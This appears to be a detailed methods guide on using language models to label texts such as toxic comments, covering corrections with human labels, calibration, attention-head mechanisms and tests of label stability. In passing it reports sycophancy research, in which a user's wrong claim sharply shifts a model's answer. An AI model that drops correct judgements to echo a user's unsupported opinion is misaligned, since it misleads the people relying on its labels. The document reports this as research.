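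Human labels on a sample of the texts can provide the missing information. Suppose they show that the model catches at least a share $a$ of toxic texts and correctly passes at least a share $b$ of the rest. If the model labels a share $w$ of all texts toxic, the true share $\theta$ must satisfy

$$\frac{w+b-1}{b} \le \theta \le \frac{w}{a}$$

with limits of 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts had judged 65% toxic. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% toxic, with $a = 0.795$ and $b = 0.871$, so the true share had to lie between 50% and 71%. Allowing for sampling error in $a$ and $b$ widened the range to between 47% and 74%.

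The range is wide because the method treats $a$ and $b$ as minimum values. If they were exact, the true share would be $(w+b-1)/(a+b-1)$, or 65%. But error rates measured on one set of texts may not hold for another. A researcher comparing two groups would need the error rates in each.

### Human labels, with or without correction

The simplest remedy is to have people label a random sample and ignore the model. Another is to use the human labels to correct the model's. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, give the basic formula for such a correction:

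$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's label for text $i$ (1 for "hostile", 0 otherwise), $Y_i$ is the human label, $S_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting that text for human labelling.

Suppose the model labels all the posts with prompt C, and people then check 200 random posts from each party. Each post has a 0.2 chance of being checked, so each correction counts five times. The checkers should find about ten missed hostile posts in the government sample, which adds 50 to the model's count of 150, giving the correct total of 200. The same check would, on average, correct the results from prompts A and B, so the choice of prompt would no longer bias the comparison.

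How much the model's labels improve the estimate depends on their accuracy. With prompt C, the standard error of the corrected government share would be about half what the 200 human labels alone would give. With prompt A, it would be only about 6% smaller than with the human labels alone, even though 85% of the model's labels are right.

This may help to explain why corrections did poorly in the tests by Baumann and colleagues. When they replaced some of the model's labels with human ones and left the rest uncorrected, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses without an effect produced a false positive. Using 100 human labels alone reduced this to around 10%. Confidence-driven inference, a correction that selects texts for human labelling where the model is likely to be wrong, reduced it to about 5%. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which uses the human labels to train a small statistical model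 that improves $g_i$ before the correction, also reduced false positives considerably.

However, the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix. That comparison favours the uncorrected mix, because a method that reports many false effects will also catch more real ones. Human labels alone are a fairer comparison. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the fewest missed or reversed effects at any given false positive rate, though the overall risk was still about 20%.

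Wang and Li got better results from correction. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3 32B on news sentences, hateful comments and reports of protests, with 300 to 500 human labels per dataset. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the typical error in the estimated differences was smaller with DSL than with human labels alone. When DSL used the model's probability for each label, the error was 8% to 21% smaller than with human labels alone. Matching this without a model would take roughly 20% to 60% more human labels. Using probabilities instead of only the model's top choice contributed little of this gain, reducing DSL's error by 0.6% to 4%.

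Applying the basic formula to the models' labels without DSL's extra step gave larger errors on the hate speech data than using human labels alone. On the protest reports, however, the uncorrected labels gave smaller errors than DSL for every model. These labels covered the whole dataset and had little bias in this case, while DSL's estimates depended on a small random sample. A researcher would still need human labels to know that the bias was small.

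The two studies also used different measures and models. Baumann and colleagues counted wrong decisions about significance with older models, while Wang and Li measured the size of the error with newer ones. As models become more accurate, correction should improve more on using human labels alone.

Camuffo and colleagues suggest that experts label 5% to 10% of the texts for such a correction. But precision depends mainly on the number of human labels rather than their share of the total, and 5% of 1,000 posts is only 50. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* lists several R packages for these corrections, including dsl, ipd and pspa.

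### Bounds for texts without a single right label

All these corrections assume that the human label is right. If a text has more than one defensible label, the corrections give a precise answer to a question that the codebook has not settled. Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds, which show the range of results that the defensible labels allow. For the share of texts with a given label, the lower bound counts none of the ambiguous texts as having that label, and the upper bound counts all of them.

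Suppose 60 posts from each party are ambiguous, and half of each set is currently labelled hostile. The government's share of hostile posts could then be anywhere from 17% to 23%, and the opposition's from 27% to 33%. The difference between the parties could be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. Only 6% of the posts are ambiguous, but this range is 12 points wide because the ambiguous posts in both groups contribute to it.

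To avoid reviewing every text, researchers can use disagreement between models as a first guess at which texts are ambiguous. They can then review a random sample and correct the guess with the same kind of formula as before. Human judgement still matters because missing ambiguous texts makes the bounds too narrow.

Nakamura and colleagues tried this on a study by Arias (2022) of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. One speech called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" without mentioning the Security Council, and the study's definition did not make clear whether that counted. The researchers judged 24 of 200 randomly sampled passages ambiguous. Across all 4,525 passages, the uncorrected model labels and DSL both gave fairly precise estimates, but the bounds were so wide that the choice among defensible labels could reverse the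 sign of an estimated effect.

These bounds describe a worst case that is probably unrealistic. Reaching them would require coding similar ambiguous passages as security language for some countries but not for others. A real codebook would apply one rule to every country, such as counting all references to human survival. Running the analysis under each plausible rule would give a narrower range and show which unsettled rule the conclusion depends on.

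## Theory and evidence from inside the models: why context moves a label

In most of these experiments, changing the prompt flipped the labels of borderline texts more often than those of clear ones. The simplest explanation is that context adds to or subtracts from a text's log-odds. With two labels and a temperature of 1, the log-odds are the difference between the two label scores. An effect of −0.8, for example, lowers a borderline comment's probability from 0.60 to 0.40 and flips its label, but lowers a clear comment's probability only from 0.95 to 0.90.

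Only a large effect can change the label of a clear text. In the pruning experiments on sycophancy, a user's wrong claim shifted Llama's log-odds by about 5.6 on average, which would lower a probability of 0.95 to 0.07.

### How small effects flip many labels

A new context usually raises some texts' scores and lowers others. Xie and Alanwar describe this scatter with a threshold model, in which each text has a hidden score and the language model assigns the label if the score is above a threshold. The scores follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. A share $D$ of the variance comes from the context and the rest from the text itself. A text's scores under two independent contexts have only the text in common, so their correlation is $1-D$.

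If the threshold is at the median, a little geometry gives the flip rate. Draw two arrows from one point, with an angle $\theta$ between them such that $\cos\theta = 1-D$. Then pick a random point from a round, bell-shaped cloud centred where the arrows start. Its distances along the two arrows behave exactly like the two scores, since each is normally distributed and their correlation is $\cos\theta$. The label flips if the point is ahead of the centre along one arrow and behind it along the other. Such points fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\theta$, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. The flip rate is therefore

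$$F = \frac{2\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}$$

If context contributes 1% of the variance, $\arccos(0.99)$ is 0.1415 and 4.5% of labels flip. If it contributes 10%, $\arccos(0.9)$ is 0.451 and 14.4% flip. For small $D$ the formula is close to $\sqrt{2D}/\pi$, so a tenfold increase in context's share of the variance roughly triples the flips, and halving the flips requires cutting that share to a quarter.

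The square root also helps explain why context effects are hard to see in measures of quality. Under a similar model, AUROC falls roughly in proportion to $D$ itself, so a small context effect flips a noticeable share of labels but barely changes AUROC.

When a label is rare, fewer texts flip overall, but a larger share of the texts with that label lose it. If a model calls 10% of comments toxic and $D$ is 1%, about 2% of all comments flip. Half of those flips remove the "toxic" label, so one in ten of the comments that had the label lose it.

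The threshold model assumes that context affects every text's score with the same variance, and that both contexts produce the same share of each label. For harm and short answers, Xie and Alanwar estimated $D$ at 0.06 to 0.24 in the five smaller models. The threshold model then predicted the share of items that would get mixed decisions across six batches with an average error of 0.4 percentage points. Across fifteen batches, its prediction was 1.8 points too low, which suggests that context affects some texts more than others.

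### Inferring the task

The threshold model doesn't explain where the context effects come from. One candidate is that the model uses the examples as evidence about which task the user wants. As Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, recount, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this amounts to implicit Bayesian inference. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write it in log-odds:

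$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')}+\log\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid c')}$$

Here $x$ is the set of examples, and $c$ and $c'$ are two possible tasks. Suppose a model starts with a 0.2 probability that the moderator counts sarcastic insults as toxic, and that a sarcastic insult labelled "toxic" is four times as likely to appear if the moderator does than if the moderator doesn't. The log-odds start at −1.39 and each such example adds 1.39, so two examples raise the probability to 0.8.

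Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly by asking a model whether it would say a given statement. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist. They also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which in their account changes the starting odds. The model's answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, as the formula predicts. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. However, the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, whereas independent examples should add evidence at a constant rate.

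An example should also matter more when its label is unexpected. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) added one labelled example to a fixed prompt and measured the change in the model's general preference for each label. On all four datasets, an example moved the preference further towards its own label if the model had given that label a low probability.

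Task inference explains why informative examples change labels, and why consistently flipped labels can teach a model a new rule while random ones can't. It doesn't explain order effects, because the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order. Tan and colleagues found such an effect in their Qwen2.5 models, whose predictions shifted away from the most recent label.

A formula that predicts the answers doesn't prove that the model is weighing hypotheses, because the curve could look much the same if each example simply added a little to the score of its own label. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes the alternative as a pattern-matcher that copies recent tokens. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change something inside the model and see how its answers change.

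### Recognising the labels and learning the mapping

Examples show a model which labels are available and which texts get them. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that largely different attention heads process these two kinds of information. They scored each head by how strongly its output pointed towards the set of labels as a whole, and by how far it favoured the correct label over the others. They then disabled the top 3% of heads on each measure, in tests on seven classification datasets with eight examples in each prompt.

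Without the heads that recognise the labels, the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the heads that learn the mapping, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. Scrambling the letters of the example texts left no mapping to learn and made the mapping heads almost irrelevant.

This division helps explain why examples with random labels can still be useful, since they show the model what an answer looks like. It also fits the toxicity experiments, where some of the benefit of examples seemed to come from correctly formatted answers. Learning the mapping lets a model follow flipped labels. But neither job alone predicts that the order of the examples should matter.

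### Copying labels from similar examples

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and copies information from those tokens in proportion. Yu and Ananiadou studied how this produces a label in two older models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. They replaced the labels in five datasets with "foo" and "bar" and showed the models two examples of each.

In each model, six heads supported "foo" and six supported "bar". Disabling the six that supported the correct label lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% on average. This mainly biased the models strongly towards the other label, rather than removing their ability to sort texts altogether. With the "foo" heads disabled, accuracy rose above 99% on texts whose correct label was "bar".

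The researchers then removed one of the two "foo" examples. In both models, the total attention to "foo" labels fell in the "foo" heads, and the attention to "bar" labels rose in the "bar" heads. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give a formula that shows why. If $n$ of $N$ examples belong to the same class as the new text, the share of a head's attention that goes to their labels is

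$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+r}$$

where $e^{L}$ is the weight of a matching label relative to a non-matching one, and $r$ is the combined weight of everything else in the prompt. Suppose $e^{L}$ is 3 and $r$ is 2. With two examples of each label, the matching labels get 60% of the attention and the others get 20%. After the removal of one matching example, the shares are 43% and 29%. The text still resembles the same examples as before, but the head now copies less of the right label. This is majority-label bias, and it follows from the fact that attention weights must add up to 1. (The removed example was also the closest to the new text, so recency may have contributed to Yu and Ananiadou's result.)

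Attention also explains part of recency bias. When Yu and Ananiadou moved the "bar" examples to the end, attention shifted from "foo" to "bar". Removing the direct influence of position from these heads reduced the variation in accuracy between example orders by 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J. Most of the variation remained, perhaps because position had already affected earlier layers.

Gao and Gao tested the copying account in three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one place, copied internal activations from one prompt into the other and measured how much the log-odds between the labels changed. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence from the other class, while keeping its label, changed the log-odds by 2.87, compared with 0.08 when the new sentence came from the same class.

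These tests suggest that the model stores the class of each example at its label token. About ninety heads in later layers then compare the new text's class with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. On a new set of prompts, transferring the output of twenty of these heads reproduced about 60% of the effect of changing the examples' classes.

Another two dozen heads push the model away from the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled these "brakes", the average log-odds of the correct label nearly tripled, but the model began to favour whichever label came last. With six examples, the brakes produced a bias against the last label, and with twelve they roughly cancelled the bias towards it. The balance between similar opposing effects might explain why GPT-3 favoured recent labels while Tan and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen2.5.

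The balance holds only on average. In half of Gao and Gao's prompts, reordering the examples moved the log-odds by more than 1, enough to lower a label's probability from 0.60 to 0.36. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) also found attention heads that favour certain positions and others that weaken the correct answer when examples conflict. Disabling both types reduced the harm from conflicting examples by more than 10%.

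Qwen3-4B also did better when labels were repeated. It produced the right label about 20% of the time with one example per label, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. A signal that some label had appeared at least twice caused the copying heads to attend to the labels. This may be one reason models in the political event experiment did so badly with placeholder names and a single example per label.

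Copying accounts for majority-label bias, some recency bias and the strong influence of similar examples. It also fits the finding that a simple vote among retrieved examples recovered most of Mistral's gain on political texts. But it can't explain why rewording an instruction changes labels when the prompt has no examples.

Gao and Gao's prompts contained only short examples and a short text to label, with no definitions or instructions, so their results don't show how a codebook competes with copied labels. Their attention formula also failed on prompts with eighteen examples. Some attention heads gave a nearly fixed total amount of attention to matching labels, and extra examples only divided it, so majority-label bias might level off in longer prompts. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) warns more generally that information about a task can be readable at one position in a model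 even when changing it there has no effect on the answer.

### What the label names already mean

Models learn associations with words like "toxic" during training. Gao and Gao measured how these associations compete with the examples in a prompt by labelling the examples with meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapping the labels. The log-odds of the answer that fits the examples are $R+P$ with normal labels and $R-P$ with swapped ones, where $R$ is the part that follows the examples and $P$ is the part that follows the words' meanings.

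| Qwen3 model | Follows examples ($R$) | Follows meaning ($P$) | Normal labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | 2.18 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | 5.40 | 0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 6.74 | 1.05 |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 7.30 | 6.75 | 14.05 | 0.55 |

Both influences grew with model size, but the influence of the examples grew faster. This may explain the earlier finding that larger models are more likely to follow flipped labels. Training the 4B model to follow instructions made both influences about 2.5 times as strong and left them almost equal.

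The subject matter of the texts can also bias a model towards a label. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave GPT-J random English words to classify as "hate" or "neutral", and it favoured neither label. When they drew the random words from a collection of tweets about hate speech, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two labels were about equally common in the collection. On datasets with strong biases like this, GPT-J rarely did better than guessing, and adding examples didn't fix this.

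Preferences from pretraining explain why models favour certain labels even when the prompt contains no examples, and why renaming a label changes the results. These preferences don't depend on the order of the examples, so they can't explain order effects on their own.

### Calibration

If a prompt pushes every text towards the same label, a researcher can estimate the push and subtract it. Zhao and colleagues do this by asking the model to label an input with no content, such as "N/A", using the same prompt and examples. Any preference for a label must then come from the prompt or the model. With one set of film reviews as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. Rescaled so that the results add up to 1, this gives

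$$\tilde{p}_j=\frac{p_j/p_j^{\text{empty}}}{\sum_k p_k/p_k^{\text{empty}}}$$

Suppose the model gives "N/A" a probability of 0.7 for "toxic" and 0.3 for "not toxic", and gives a comment 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the comment's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the comment's label changes from "toxic" to "not toxic". The method subtracts 0.85 from every comment's log-odds of "toxic", which is equivalent to raising the threshold for that label from 0.5 to 0.7.

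Contextual calibration improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points in GPT-2 and GPT-3. It assumes that the model should give each label the same probability when the input is empty. If a random sample of examples had created a useful preference for the more common label, calibration would remove that too.

"N/A" isn't always neutral either. Fei and colleagues found that GPT-J associated it with positive sentiment. Their domain-context calibration instead uses 20 strings of random words from the texts to be labelled and averages the probabilities the model gives them. If the average for "hate" is 0.95, the correction lowers a tweet's probability of "hate" from 0.90 to 0.32. On three sets of tweets with strong biases, GPT-3's average macro-F1 was 47.4% without calibration, 49.8% with contextual calibration and 61.8% with the domain-context version.

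Random words can also mislead a model when the task is to compare two texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, point out that if "N/A" replaces both a question and its answer, the model may decide that they match. Batch calibration uses real texts instead. The model labels each one in its own prompt, and the researcher subtracts each label's average score across the $M$ texts:

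$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\left[p(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y\mid x_i)\right]$$

With two labels and probabilities as scores, batch calibration labels a comment toxic if its probability of being toxic is above the batch average. The method needs no extra calls to the model and did best on average across 13 tasks with PaLM 2. But it makes each label depend on the other texts in the batch, even though they never share a prompt. If a batch of harmless comments has an average probability of 0.10, a comment with 0.15 is labelled toxic. Batch calibration can also undo a legitimate change. If a broader definition of toxicity raises every comment's probability by the same amount, the average rises by that amount too, and the labels stay the same.

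Tan and colleagues' surprise calibration is meant for prompts that show different examples for each text, where re-estimating the bias each time would take a lot of computation. For each example, the researchers record the probability the model gives the correct label just before seeing it. The surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a surprise of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. A small neural network, trained on texts with known labels, predicts the correction from the sequence of surprises. On eight datasets, the method improved average performance by 4.6% for Qwen2.5 3B and 3.5% for the 7B version. Unlike the other methods, it needs labelled training data.

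Correcting a preference that applies equally to every text can't remove effects that differ from text to text. Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold so that their models flagged as many items in batches as they did one at a time. Before the adjustment, the majority label from fifteen batches disagreed with the single-item label on 12.6% of items, and afterwards it still disagreed on 10.4%. Most of the disagreement was therefore specific to individual items, which fits the threshold model better than a constant shift in log-odds.

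### Hidden probabilities and written reasoning

All four methods need the model's label probabilities, but *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) notes that these are not directly accessible in deployment. A researcher who sees only the written label could run the same prompt many times and count how often each label appears. A hundred runs would cost 100 times as much as one, and an estimated probability of 0.60 would still have a standard error of about five percentage points.

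Surprise calibration also needs the probabilities of the example labels in the prompt. If a model doesn't return these probabilities, getting them takes one extra call per example, according to *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026).

Reasoning before the answer creates a further problem. If the model writes a text $r$ before its label, the overall probability of a label is an average over everything it might have written:

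$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,r)$$

The probability at the label is only $P(y\mid x,r)$, where $r$ is the one piece of reasoning the model happened to write. If that reasoning ends with "so the comment is toxic", the probability of "toxic" will be close to 1. Subtracting 0.85 from the log-odds would lower a probability of 0.99 only to 0.98. The prompt may already have influenced the model's arguments, which a correction at the final word can't change. An empty input doesn't help much either, since the model would probably reason about the missing comment. Estimating the overall probability would require many complete runs for every text, and reasoning adds compute to each run.

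## How to test whether a model's labels are stable

A team can test its labels for drift without seeing the model's probabilities. It needs a sample of its own texts, a model that stays the same throughout, and a record of every label. The team has the model label the same texts repeatedly, changing one part of the prompt at a time. Most of this testing needs no human labels, so the team can do it before paying for accuracy checks.

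*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends writing several paraphrases of the prompt, running them on a subset of the data and comparing the labels using Krippendorff's alpha. A fuller test also varies the examples, opinions and batches, and separates their effects from random variation.

### Measure the noise first

Suppose the moderation team draws 200 comments at random from those it plans to label. Choosing only difficult comments would overstate the flip rate, and choosing only obvious ones would understate it. The team records the exact model version, temperature, full prompt and answer format, and puts each comment in a separate prompt.

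The team then labels all 200 comments twice with the identical prompt. The share of labels that differ between the two runs is the noise. Both runs should use the settings planned for the real work, because a test at temperature 0 can't measure the noise in labels produced at temperature 1. The team should count unreadable answers separately, so that they aren't mistaken for changed labels.

At temperature 0, two identical runs may hardly differ, so almost any change to the prompt looks important by comparison. Xie and Alanwar therefore used a second baseline, a trivial change such as renaming the identifier attached to each item. If new examples flip no more labels than a new identifier does, the examples are probably not what makes the labels unstable.

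### Change one thing at a time

| What changes | How to change it | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Example set | Draw new examples from the same labelled pool | Number of examples and label balance |
| Example order | Shuffle the examples | The examples themselves |
| Label balance | Go from five of each label to eight and two | Number of examples |
| Wording | Paraphrase the instruction | Rules, examples and answer format |
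| Label order | List "not toxic" before "toxic" | Everything else |
| Stated opinion | Add "This one looks toxic to me" | Length of the prompt, using a neutral remark for comparison |
| Batch | Put each comment in two different random batches | Codebook and batch size |

Trying one new example set shows only how the labels differ between that set and the original. Five sets give ten pairs to compare, which is a much better guide to how the labels would have differed with another researcher's examples. When testing changes in wording, someone who didn't write the paraphrases should check that they ask for the same thing, which was doubtful for some of Liu's prompts.

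The stated opinion should be compared with a neutral remark, because extra text can itself affect the labels. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of open models score research proposals, and added facts about each proposal to some prompts. Relevant facts slightly narrowed the gap between the versions' scores, but irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. Without the irrelevant facts as a control, the researchers would have attributed the narrowing to the content of the relevant facts.

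Camuffo and colleagues used a similar control when they told GPT-4o that someone backed one of two businesses. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk shifted the model's answer by about 13 percentage points compared with naming one of the researchers. Since every prompt contained an endorsement, the difference came from the name. A moderation team can make a similar comparison by stating in one prompt that a comment looks toxic and in another that it looks harmless.

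If the team labels comments in batches, it should label the same comments in two different random groupings and compare the labels to measure how much neighbouring comments affect them. It should also compare the batched labels with labels from single-comment prompts to see whether batching shifts the labels overall.

### A worked example

Suppose 6 of the 200 labels differ between the two identical runs, so the noise is 3%. With a new set of examples, 24 labels differ from the first run. Of these, 20 changed from "not toxic" to "toxic" and 4 changed the other way. The flip rate is 24/200, or 12%, and the net shift is (20 − 4)/200, or 8 percentage points towards "toxic".

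An exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, shows whether the shift in one direction could be chance. If the new examples had no overall lean, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{24}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.0015$$

The sum covers 0 to 4 flips in the rarer direction, and the factor of 2 is there because flips could have been more common in either direction. The calculation leaves out the 176 comments that kept their label.

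Suppose instead that 12 labels had changed in each direction. The flip rate would still be 12%, but the net shift would be zero and the test would give a p-value of 1. This would be acceptable for a team that only reports the overall share of toxic comments, but not for a team that removes comments, because 24 users would get a different decision. A high p-value in this test therefore doesn't mean that the labels are stable.

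The team needs a separate test to show that 24 flips are more than noise. It counts the comments whose labels differed from the first run only in the repeat run, and those whose labels differed only with the new examples. If the prompts were equivalent, a comment would be equally likely to fall into either group. The evidence is weakest if no comment flipped in both runs, which gives 6 comments against 24 and a p-value of about 0.0014.

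| Comparison with the first run | To "toxic" | To "not toxic" | Flip rate | Net shift | p, one-way lean | p, more flips than noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical prompt | 3 | 3 | 3% | 0 | 1 | – |
| New examples | 20 | 4 | 12% | +8 points | 0.0015 | At most 0.0014 |
| New examples, balanced flips | 12 | 12 | 12% | 0 | 1 | At most 0.0014 |

These rates are rough because the test used only 200 comments. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 17% for the 12% flip rate, and from about 1% to 6% for the 3% noise rate. A team that tests all seven changes at the usual threshold of 0.05 would have up to a 30% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. Dividing the threshold by seven, to about 0.007, corrects for this, and the result with the new examples is still statistically significant.

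Statistical significance doesn't show whether the drift is large enough to matter. The team should choose a tolerance before the test, based on how it will use the labels. For example, it might accept a flip rate up to 5 points above the noise and a net shift of up to 2 points.

The 24 comments are also few enough for two moderators to label using the codebook, without seeing which label came from which prompt. If the moderators agree with the new label on 20 of the 24, the new examples probably taught the model something about the rule. If they agree with it on about half, the change looks like arbitrary drift.

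### Test conflicts and corrections

Flip rates don't show whether the model follows the codebook. To test that, the team can run a smaller version of Mishra and colleagues' relabelling audit with a realistic codebook revision. For example, if the team decides that sarcasm no longer counts as toxic, it can have the model label 50 sarcastic comments under four prompts. The prompts use the same examples but pair either the old or the new rule with either the old or the new example labels.

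Say the model labels 5 of the 50 comments "not toxic" when both the rule and the examples are old, and 45 when both are new. With the new rule and the old examples, it labels 20 "not toxic". The revision should have changed 40 labels but changed only 15, so the outdated examples cancelled more than half of its effect. The two prompts with the new rule contain the same example texts in the same order, so the labels on those examples must explain the difference, apart from noise.

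The team also needs to check that the model still accepts warranted corrections. A model that ignored everything except the comment would score perfectly on every flip test but be useless for a new codebook. Ma and colleagues found that training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to correct real errors.

To test whether a model's labels are stable, the team can collect 40 comments that the model labelled wrongly and 40 that it labelled correctly, as judged by people who know the codebook. The team then runs each comment again with two separate prompts, one that adds a rule settling the case and one that adds an unsupported opinion against the model's label. When the prompt includes the rule, a good model should correct most of its errors and keep its correct labels. It should rarely abandon a correct label because of the opinion. Some of the 40 errors would disappear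 in a repeat run anyway, so the team should also rerun the original prompt and compare the correction rates.

### The Prompt Stability Score

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, automated part of this procedure in a Python package, promptstability. Their Prompt Stability Score applies Krippendorff's alpha, which researchers use to measure agreement between human coders, by treating each run of the model, or each version of the prompt, as a separate coder.

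One of the score's two forms, the intra-prompt score, measures agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. In the main tests, GPT-3.5 labelled up to 500 texts 30 times each. The package recalculates alpha after every run, which shows how many runs it takes for the score to settle.

The inter-prompt score measures how well a model's labels agree across paraphrases of the same prompt. A language model called PEGASUS writes the paraphrases, which stray further from the original as its temperature rises. At low temperatures they resemble what another researcher might write, but at high temperatures they can become garbled. Barrie and colleagues generated ten paraphrases at each of 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0. They kept the labelling model's temperature at 0.1 and left the answer-format instruction unchanged. They then plotted alpha against PEGASUS's temperature.

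They suggest 0.8 as a rough benchmark, borrowed from research on human coders. If alpha stays above 0.8 up to a paraphraser temperature of about 2, the team can then check accuracy. A lower score is a reason to look at the paraphrases that lowered it, sharpen the rules or try a better model.

On 12 tasks from six datasets, most labels were repeatable when the prompt stayed the same, but labels were less stable when it was paraphrased. Even at fairly low paraphraser temperatures, agreement (alpha) dropped below 0.8 or fluctuated widely for several tasks, including judging the tone of news articles and attitudes to Donald Trump in tweets.

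A low score can have causes other than unstable judgement. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered in the wrong format when sorting survey responses by political issue, and removing those answers raised the scores sharply. Removing them hardly helped when the task was to guess a person's vote from a profile with no political information. GPT-4o mini was about as unstable as GPT-3.5 on those profiles, although it did better on the other difficult tasks, so the profiles probably contained too little information for a stable answer.

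Contradictions in the original prompt can also make labels unstable. The prompt for news articles gave the choice as "positive or negative", but the answer format also allowed "neutral". Some paraphrases might have made this contradiction more or less noticeable, which could account for part of the instability.

A high score can also mislead, because alpha is 1 even when ten paraphrases all lead the model to the same mistake. Alpha combines all the prompts into one score, so it doesn't show which prompt is unusual or whether labels moved in one direction. A table of Liu's pairwise agreement rates makes it easy to spot a prompt whose labels differ from those of all the others.

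The package's confidence intervals are probably too narrow to show how much the score would vary with other texts. According to the paper's appendix, the code resamples individual labels, as if two labels for the same text were independent. Resampling whole texts, with all their labels, would be safer.

Cost is rarely an obstacle. The main tests produced about 3.1 million labels for $158. A random 2% of those labels, which would have cost about $3, reproduced the basic pattern for most datasets.

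### How many prompts, repeats and models

Camuffo and colleagues describe the size of a stability test with three numbers: $P$ versions of the prompt, $S$ repeats of each, and $M$ models from different families. For a single label per text, they suggest at least 3 prompts, 10 repeats and 1 model, or 30 calls per text. They recommend 3 to 5 prompts, 20 repeats and 2 models, or 120 to 200 calls per text. For 200 comments, the minimum is 6,000 calls and the recommended range is 24,000 to 40,000.

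The team samples the repeated labels at a temperature of about 1 to expose the variation. Once it has fixed its rules for combining labels, it can label the full collection with a single run at temperature 0.

More repeats are not always the best use of a budget. For one model, suppose a text's score varies between wordings with variance $\sigma_P^2$ and between repeats of one wording with variance $\sigma_S^2$. The error variance of the average score is then

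$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{PS}$$

If both variances are 1, three prompts with ten repeats each give a variance of 1/3 + 1/30, or 0.37. Ten prompts with three repeats each also use 30 calls but give 0.13. Extra repeats reduce only the second term, so a team should use enough of them to measure the noise and use the remaining calls for more prompts. Camuffo and colleagues leave open the best division between prompts and repeats and suggest that simulations could help find it.

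Using more prompts can't remove a model's own preference. When Camuffo and colleagues gave six models the same pair of business descriptions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose business A every time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose business B 85% of the time. These models are old and this was only one comparison, but running a second model is an easy way to discover such a preference.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that repeated calls can make a score stable without making it accurate. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine models needed only one call per essay to meet a common standard of reproducibility, and the other three needed two. Yet the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. Averaging more calls would only have measured each model's severity more precisely.

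### Confidence is a poor warning

A team that checks only low-confidence labels will miss some of the unstable ones. Xie and Alanwar tested this on harmful comments and short exam answers. They classed an item as low-confidence if the model gave a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 when judging it alone. Between two random batches, 14% to 38% of decisions on low-confidence items changed, depending on the model and task, but so did 6% to 21% of decisions on the other items.

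Models label most items with high confidence, so even a low flip rate among those items can account for most of the flips. Suppose a model labels 10% of comments with low confidence, and 30% of those labels flip, along with 10% of the rest. Out of every 100 comments, 3 low-confidence labels and 9 high-confidence labels would flip. Reviewing only the low-confidence labels would miss three-quarters of the flips.

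Disagreement between prompt variants is a more direct sign of an unstable label. If five wordings of the prompt all give a comment the same label, the label is at least robust to rewording. A 3–2 split is a reason to review the comment.

### After a failed test

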